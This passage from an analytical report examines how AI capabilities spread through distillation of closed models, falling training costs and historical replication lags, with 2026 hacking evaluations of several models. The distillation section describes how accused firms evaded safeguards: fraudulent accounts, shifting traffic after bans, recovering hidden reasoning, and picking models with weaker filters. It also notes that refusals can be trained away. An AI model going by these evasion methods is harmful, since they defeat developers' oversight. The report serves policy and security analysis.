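Suppose the prompt is "Why is 91 not prime?" and the teacher replies "Divisible by seven", which we can count as three tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The last is low because the student gave "three" a higher probability than "seven". The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities (0.69, 0.22 and 1.61), which is 0.84. After some training, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, which would reduce the loss to 0.13 and raise the student's chance of producing the whole reply from 8% to 68%.

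The student may have learned only to answer "seven" when asked about 91, and it might still fail on 119, which is also divisible by seven. If the teacher had written out its attempts to divide 91 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the student would have had a method to imitate. This is why distillers especially want a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before its final answer, and why developers try to hide it.

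A builder with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which provide more information than the single token it outputs. Closed services generally return little more than text, but a distiller can still have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student could then learn to do things that were never in the teacher's answers.

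### What passes to the student

Early evidence suggested that student models picked up style much more easily than ability. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily. Their answers copied ChatGPT's fluent, confident, well-organised style but were often wrong. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

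DeepSeek reported very different results with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The company trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked reasoning. One with 32 billion weights, built on Alibaba's Qwen, scored 72.6% on a demanding American mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. The same base model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without R1's answers, so copying R1's reasoning worked much better than training the small model to develop its own.

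The two findings are compatible. DeepSeek started from better base models, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and its training examples contained whole chains of reasoning, while Gudibande and colleagues mostly used ordinary chat replies. Distillation seems good at teaching a model to use abilities it already partly has. It is worse at supplying facts missing from the answers, and it can't give a small network the capacity of a large one. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on the same competition.

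The student may also learn some of the teacher's safer behavior. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students produced less toxic text than the base models had. But the developer's monitoring software does not come with the student, and the student's owner can train the refusals away. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers contain little about either subject, presumably because general reasoning helps with both. The company has given no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is large, blocking dangerous questions will not be enough to stop these abilities from spreading through distillation.

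The answers themselves are cheap. A group that bought 800,000 of them, each 5,000 tokens long, at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens would pay $100,000. That is well within the $1 million budget RAND assigns to a criminal gang. But the gang would have little reason to buy them if a company had already distilled a better model and published the weights.

### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, published by The News, quotes OpenAI as saying that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had hidden where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

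Eleven days later, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It had caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

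In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese companies, and the numbers it alleged were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
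| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, which may not all have become training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's replies. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba and Zhipu also used Claude as a research assistant, to help build training environments or grade other models' answers.

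The US government largely backed the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six firms of distillation and called it the core of their development strategy. It also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure left out the true cost of the distilled data.

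The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its base model, V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out in August 2025 or later. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3. As written, the list is poor evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1.

The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This claim is much more direct than The Decoder's conjecture, though the agencies did not publish the data behind it. In its September account of Moonshot, Anthropic mainly discusses its Opus models.

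The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek's researchers answered an earlier version of the charge when *Nature* published their R1 paper in September 2025. They said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used for its base model would have included some AI-written text. China's embassy called the White House's version of the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times by the time the paper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian said that distillation was common across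 the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder".

Tian is right that Anthropic has a commercial interest, and outsiders can't check its counts. Still, the company says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Inventing that would be a considerable legal risk. Large-scale collection quite likely took place, but how much the collected data contributed to the finished models is far less certain.

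### Whether the copies fall short

On April 23, 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Kratsios judged that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they may appear comparable on selected tests and cost far less (Defense One, 2026).

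The next day Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was. Lebovic's evidence was ten hacking tests based on flaws that Lebovic's team had found, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so a model could not have memorised them. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model that people suspected Zhipu of distilling. Even a small Qwen model, which can run on a laptop when compressed, beat Opus 4.6 in some of the tests.

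Ten tests in one field can't show that the students were better overall, and Lebovic did not say they were. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the newest American models at the time, still beat GLM 5.1, and no one had proved that GLM 5.1 was distilled. But a student can overtake one of its teachers, because its builder may start from a strong base model, collect answers from several teachers and add its own reinforcement learning. Kratsios's claim holds best for a builder who only imitates, and none of the accused companies does only that.

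The gap between a copy and the original may not matter much for misuse, since a criminal needs only a model that can do the job, and several of these companies publish their models' weights.

### Proving and preventing distillation

A developer can tell from its records that a rival collected answers, but not what the rival did with them. The finished model provides only weak evidence of how it was trained. If a Chinese model calls itself Claude, its builder may have trained it on Claude's answers, or the model may have learned the name from the many AI-written pages on the web. Builders also buy transcripts. Anthropic says SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so the original requests would have come from real users with no connection to SenseTime.

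A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the teacher's answers, could provide better evidence. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a watermark can leave detectable traces in a student even when only 5% of the student's training text is watermarked. But the developer has to add the watermark in advance, and a distiller who rewrites the answers before training might weaken it.

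Even solid proof of copying would not show how much the copying helped. Measuring that would require training the same model again without the teacher's answers, as DeepSeek did with its own small models. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that public disclosures don't quantify how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026) that neither Chinese nor American law has a workable definition of distillation, which was why American companies had lobbied their government instead of suing. American companies also disagree with one another about distillation. In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter defending it as an essential technique and asking policymakers not to confuse it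 with unauthorised data collection.

Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive. Anthropic bans accounts, asks suspicious users to prove their identity and shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the original. But when Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. Moonshot and DeepSeek both found a way to recover the hidden reasoning. The American agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A legitimate customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it.

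Anthropic's best evidence that safeguards can work comes from Zhipu's attempt to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable before the release of GLM 5.3. Fable's safeguards spoiled enough of the answers that Zhipu gave up on it. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A strict developer can therefore protect its own model fairly well, but much of the benefit is lost if a competitor offers a similar model with weaker safeguards.

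Withholding a model from the general public works better. Anthropic does this with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and has seen no attempts to distil either. It gives up sales as a result, and the protection lasts only until someone sells a similarly capable model to the public.

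## The falling cost of reaching a fixed capability

A builder who neither steals a model nor trains on its answers has to pay for the training. According to premise 2, either the price of a dangerous capability falls until dangerous groups can afford it, or someone who can already afford it gives the result away. Whether a small group could ever afford it depends on how fast the price falls and how much of the cost is for things that do not get cheaper.

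### Why the cost falls

Each year, better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing, and each unit of computing also costs less. Many language models before 2017, for example, used a design called an LSTM, which read a text one word at a time. Its successor, the transformer, processes all the words of a passage at once during training, so it makes much better use of chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Researchers call a change like this a gain in algorithmic efficiency when it achieves the same test score with fewer arithmetic operations.

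Operations get cheaper because manufacturers make better chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement at about 1.3-fold a year, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. At those rates, the price of an operation halves every 20 to 32 months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so small buyers may not get the full benefit.

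The combined effect can be large. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training a program to recognise what is in a photograph. Reaching 93% accuracy on a standard collection of images cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

A simple formula describes the fall:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/a) × 2^(−t/h)

C₀ is the cost of the training run that first reached the capability, and C(t) is the cost of reaching the same capability t months later. Every a months, better algorithms halve the amount of computing needed, and every h months, better chips halve the price of computing.

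Suppose the first run cost $100 million, better algorithms halve the computing needed every 8 months (a = 8), and the price of computing halves every 30 months (h = 30). After three years, the computing needed has halved 4.5 times, to about 1/23 of the original amount. The price of each operation has halved 1.2 times, to a little under half the original price. The run now costs about $1.9 million, and better algorithms account for most of the saving.

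The formula also gives the time until a builder with a budget B can afford the run:

t = log₂(C₀/B) ÷ (1/a + 1/h)

With the same numbers, the cost halves every 6.3 months. A company with $10 million would wait 21 months to afford the run. A criminal group with $1 million, RAND's figure for a single operation, would wait three and a half years, and a person with $10,000 would wait seven. If the first run had cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, each of them would wait another 21 months.

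### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 Epoch AI study of 231 models, found that the computing needed to reach a set level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate comes from a fitted equation that relates how well each model predicted text to its size, its training data and its date.

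The study covered only pre-training, and its equation treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, called that assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and acknowledged that it could have biased the result in either direction.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from test scores instead. Models soon reach the top of any single test, so the team combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

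C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differed in size but shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get that improvement from computing alone, a developer would have to multiply the computing by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. A fixed capability therefore needs about six times less computing each year, so the halving time, a, is about 4.6 months. The estimate of k is weak because it rests on only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 family alone, the computing needed falls fourfold a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone, it falls twentyfold.

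*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, measures how quickly the computing needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, it draws a line through the models that reached that score with less computing than any earlier model. The computing needed for a score of 20, roughly GPT-4's level, fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025. Across all the scores, the median rate of decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

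Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so neither summary figure is very reliable. Some of the apparent progress may also come from developers tuning newer models to the tests. MIRI's overall judgement was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

The two studies' estimates differ partly because of distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers. Ho and colleagues left out the ones they knew about, while MIRI kept them because a builder who is catching up can also use distillation. The sixfold figure is therefore the better guide to independent reconstruction, while MIRI's figures apply to builders who also distill existing models.

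Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that methods become ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At the tenfold rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Ho gave this as a reason to be suspicious of such numbers, because the two models' designs are not very different. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models.

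The most recent estimate is also one of the lowest. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four studies and estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls about 2.5-fold a year, halving about every nine months. Half the weight in this estimate is on the cost of running models, because the paper is about whether automated AI research could accelerate itself. The estimate is therefore an imperfect guide to training costs.

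Several other estimates also fall between six and eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is sceptical of this agreement. Its three examples are Epoch AI's figure for training compute, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the price of running open models. These estimates are for different quantities, so their similarity is weaker confirmation than it appears.

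### The example with newer estimates

The table repeats the $100 million example with these figures. Every row except the first is based on the assumption that chips improve 1.3-fold a year, which makes h about 32 months.

| Source of the algorithmic estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | a, in months | Cost after three years | Time until the run costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.8-fold | 8 | $1.9 million | 3.5 years |
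| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 9 | $2.9 million | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 | $210,000 | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 | $46,000 | 1.8 years |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2.8 | $5,700 | 1.4 years |

The newer estimates of the cost after three years differ by a factor of about 500. The choice of h, the yearly rate of chip improvement, matters much less. Using Tadepalli's figure for algorithms, the cost would be $1.9 million instead of $2.9 million if chips improved 1.5-fold a year.

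The estimates differ much less on when the run becomes affordable than on what it costs in a given year. Whichever estimate is right, the cost falls to $1 million between one and a half and four years after the first developer pays $100 million. This range is more useful than the costs to a government deciding how long it has to prepare. The lower costs in the table are also the least reliable, because MIRI's data cover only about two and a half years and nobody has observed costs falling twentyfold a year for three years.

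### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Cheaper training helps rich developers as well as poor ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown's model of this has two steps. Money invested in computing, i, buys a number of operations, and those operations produce a level of performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h represents chips and f_a represents algorithms, and both improve over time. As a result, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given amount of money also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

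If every developer's budget stays constant, the one with the largest budget reaches each new capability first. In the original example, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget follows 21 months later. By then the leader has used the same improvements to move further ahead. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear at a few large companies some time before anyone else has them, and governments can identify and supervise those companies.

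The first developer to reach a capability may not be the first to notice it. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer who tests poorly may learn what a model can do only after releasing it. Some dangers may also appear in small, specialised models. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3, released the same year. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

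Large developers increase their spending over time. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Large developers also keep many of their improvements secret. Both practices widen their lead, but their higher spending doesn't make an older capability more expensive to reproduce.

The lead may also stop mattering in some fields. Once a model does a job about as well as anyone needs, further investment adds little, and poorer developers catch up. Even a large lead might not help defenders. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that cannot find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

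### What a gaming card can do

Individuals can run capable models long before they can afford to train them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. The full analysis, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, found that one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

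However, the card's owner didn't train the model. Someone else paid for the training and published the weights, so the finding supports only the second half of premise 2.

Training GPT-4 on one high-end gaming card, by contrast, would take over 3,000 years by a rough calculation. Its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and such a card might sustain 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. If the computing needed for a GPT-4-level score fell 8.6-fold a year until July 2025, as MIRI's data suggest, the time would have dropped to about 20 years by then. If the trend continued, it would drop to one year by about the end of 2026.

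That forecast is fragile because it ignores the card's limited memory and because many of the most efficient models probably learned from larger ones. GPT-4 is also much weaker than the models that now cause concern. But the trend worries people who want to control AI through its hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of this trend ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, warns that such control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before then, any rule based on the size of a training run would have to cover smaller and smaller runs.

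### Costs outside the final run

The formula covers one successful training run. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs, data and staff. In 2024, the final training runs of OpenAI's released models accounted for only about a tenth of its research computing.

Extra computing is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because the price of computing keeps falling and even a large multiple only delays the copier. If a copier's failures and experiments took nine times as much computing as the final run, the total would be ten times the formula's figure. In the original example, that would add a delay of 21 months.

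Unlike the cost of computing, wages don't halve every few months. Suppose the copier needs ten engineers for a year, at a total cost of $2 million. Three years after the first run, the whole project costs $3.9 million. After five years, the training run costs only about $140,000, but the project still costs over $2.1 million. The total can never fall below $2 million, so a group with $1 million could not afford the project however cheap computing became. AI agents that do research work for a few hundred dollars could lower this barrier, and how quickly they improve may matter more than how quickly chips do.

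According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on good data, including the practice tasks they use in reinforcement learning. A developer reproducing an existing capability can save much of this money by using public datasets or another model's answers.

Some published comparisons also leave out the computing used to train an earlier model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) report in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that the computing major developers needed for a modest score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version with the larger one as its teacher. The computing counted for Minitron 4B is about what the retraining alone would have taken. The 50-fold fall applies to someone who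 already has the larger model, but much of it would disappear for a builder starting from nothing.

An outsider may also be much less efficient than the developers who set the trend. Using data on 809 models, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, needed about a sixtieth of the computing that small developers needed for the same score. In the original example, a 60-fold gap in efficiency would delay a builder by about three years. The gap would not necessarily grow, because part of the progress reached everyone. Mertens and colleagues estimated this shared progress at 7.5-fold between their earliest and latest groups of models, which were roughly a year and a half apart.

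### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, raise a more fundamental doubt about *a*. An earlier estimate put the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main improvements. Most individual changes reduced the computing needed by less than half. Even after including improvements they had not tested themselves, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

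Gundlach and colleagues think most of the rest came from changes that help more as models get larger. The clearest case is the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much computing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with the most computing. However, they extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger than any they had carried out, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain.

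Methods that work best at large scale make it cheaper to copy a $100 million model, because that model is itself large-scale. But a new design cuts the cost of reaching a fixed target only once. If the measured yearly gains came largely from applying a few good designs to ever larger training runs, the cost of copying the same model would not keep falling at that rate.

In a pessimistic calculation from Tadepalli's figures, efficiency would improve by about 9% a year if only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale continued. The $100 million run would still cost $35 million after three years, and its cost would take 13 years to fall to $1 million.

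Recent models have improved much faster than that. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. Both are transformers, so a new basic design cannot explain the gain, but better data, distillation and post-training could. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers short of compute might look for algorithms that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The pessimistic calculation therefore probably underestimates the rate of improvement, though it is a good reason not to extend the fastest estimates many years ahead.

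### The cost of running the model

Someone who has a model may still be unable to afford to run it. Newer models often reason at length before answering, which lets developers spend less on training but makes each user spend more on running the model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that, of the same two Qwen models, the newer one was cheaper to train but is more expensive to run, because it costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens.

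Running costs are falling as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on several kinds of test. After allowing for competition and cheaper chips, it attributed a drop by a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

A single attack already costs little. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with an open-weight model. Ten thousand attempts would cost $460,000, about half the budget RAND assigns to a criminal group. Running costs are therefore more likely to limit how many targets a group can attack than whether it can attack at all. They may matter more for tasks at the limit of what models can do, where one success can take a lot of computing.

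### Adding a capability to an existing model

The calculations so far have assumed that the builder trains a model from scratch, but post-training can add a capability to an existing base model. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many tests. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Post-training also improved Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

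Teaching models to reason has produced large gains. On some tests, early reasoning models did as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much computing. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Some of the improvement comes from the extra computing that reasoning models use when they answer.

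For a copier with a suitable base model, C₀ is only the cost of post-training. If that were $10 million instead of $100 million, it would fall within a $1 million budget after 21 months, instead of the 42 in the original example. The $10 million is an assumption, and developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to measure how fast its cost is falling. The saving also requires somebody to have released a good enough base model, so a small group's cost may depend more on what large companies choose to publish than on a or h.

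## How long rebuilding has taken so far

In past cases, the lag between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a model that others can obtain has ranged from about four months to two years. These cases are a useful check on the cost formula, which gives only the time until a builder could afford to reproduce a capability. Whether anyone does so and then shares the result also depends on skill, motives and access to chips.

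### Four earlier cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news and spam. Its paper described the network and how OpenAI had chosen the training text, but OpenAI did not release the text or the training code. Six months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a model of the same size. They had adapted another research group's public code, collected similar web pages and used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. Their model did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the usual language tests. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

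GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and cost millions of dollars in computing. Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a study for the research group Rethink Priorities. DeepMind had trained a larger model, Gopher, by the end of 2020 but published nothing about it for another year. Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea announced models of similar size in the spring of 2021. Outsiders could not get a copy of a model this size until May 2022, when Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it. Two months later, an international collaboration of about 1,000 researchers let anyone download BLOOM, which it had trained on a French public supercomputer.

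A rival took about seven months to rebuild GPT-3, but a copy wasn't publicly available for two years. Cottier concluded that the price of computing and a shortage of engineering skill held most other groups back. One of these groups was EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out in 2020 to build an open version of GPT-3. A cloud company supplied the chips, and by February 2022 the volunteers had a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

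In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as drugs and DNA. The paper described the network in detail, and most of the training data was public, but the companies withheld the code and weights. Outsiders could use the model only through a website with a daily limit. In November 2024, a small team led by two MIT graduate students, Jeremy Wohlwend and Gabriele Corso, released Boltz-1, which was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 in the team's tests and free for anyone to use. A start-up, Chai Discovery, had released a comparable model two months earlier. Specialised models like these need so little computing that a university laboratory can train one.

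OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that o1 did better when it reasoned for longer, but it hid the reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 and its weights four months later. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. It said the computing for R1's post-training cost only $294,000, but this leaves out the base model and the company's earlier research. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already owned thousands of AI chips. If American officials are right that DeepSeek distilled American models, R1 was not a fully independent reconstruction.

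| Original | Copy with available weights | Lag | Builder of the copy | What the builder could learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Two recent graduates | A paper and similar public code |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Meta | A paper with much of the recipe |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 months | University team | A detailed paper and public data |
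| o1, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 months | DeepSeek | An announcement and the model's answers |

The GPT-3 case is the slowest largely because the companies that could afford to rebuild the model did not want to give it away. A two-year delay in a capability's spread may therefore reflect a business decision that another company could reverse in a week. The four cases also probably make copying look quicker than it usually is, because people are more likely to remember models that somebody copied. In a broader survey in November 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test.

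### Claude Mythos Preview meets its first rivals

None of those four originals could do much damage. The best test of premise 2 for a dangerous capability is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and withheld from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. Every leading developer was already training its models in the same areas, so a rival might reach similar hacking skill without changing its approach.

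The jump was large. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that the best models in February could barely develop an exploit, even in simulations with most defences switched off. They expected models at Mythos Preview's level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months (November 2026 to May 2027).

Another American company soon came close to matching Mythos Preview. On April 30 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). OpenAI must have been building GPT-5.5 before it saw Anthropic's announcement, because three weeks is far too short to copy a frontier model. This looks more like Diffie and Hellman's independent discovery than like the Soviet bomb.

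How close GPT-5.5 came to Mythos Preview depends on the skill. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. Epoch AI notes that sceptics used GPT-5.5's results to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. They had a point about general hacking skill, but Mythos Preview had a clear lead in building exploits, the skill Anthropic had given as a main reason for restricting it.

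### What open models could not do in July

For the first three months, open-weight models remained far behind. The Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but it scored only 21.4% on ExploitBench.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and did better, though still not well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports an ExploitBench score of 32%. The benchmark contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards marks for each stage of an attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which gives the attacker control of the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 (49%). Even allowing for luck, Kimi K3's true success rate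 is unlikely to be above about 7%.

On the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters had kept exploit-building out of the answers available for distillation. In July, these results gave good reason to think that open-weight models were falling further behind in the skill that worried people most.

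But Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. If the target is completing the attack at least once, Kimi K3, which Moonshot was about to publish, reached it less than four months after Mythos Preview. By then, the best closed models had improved and were succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten.

An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence for a 10% rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. A real target might also notice the failed attempts.

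### GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Zhipu released the weights about two weeks later, after a delay for safety testing, which was nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement.

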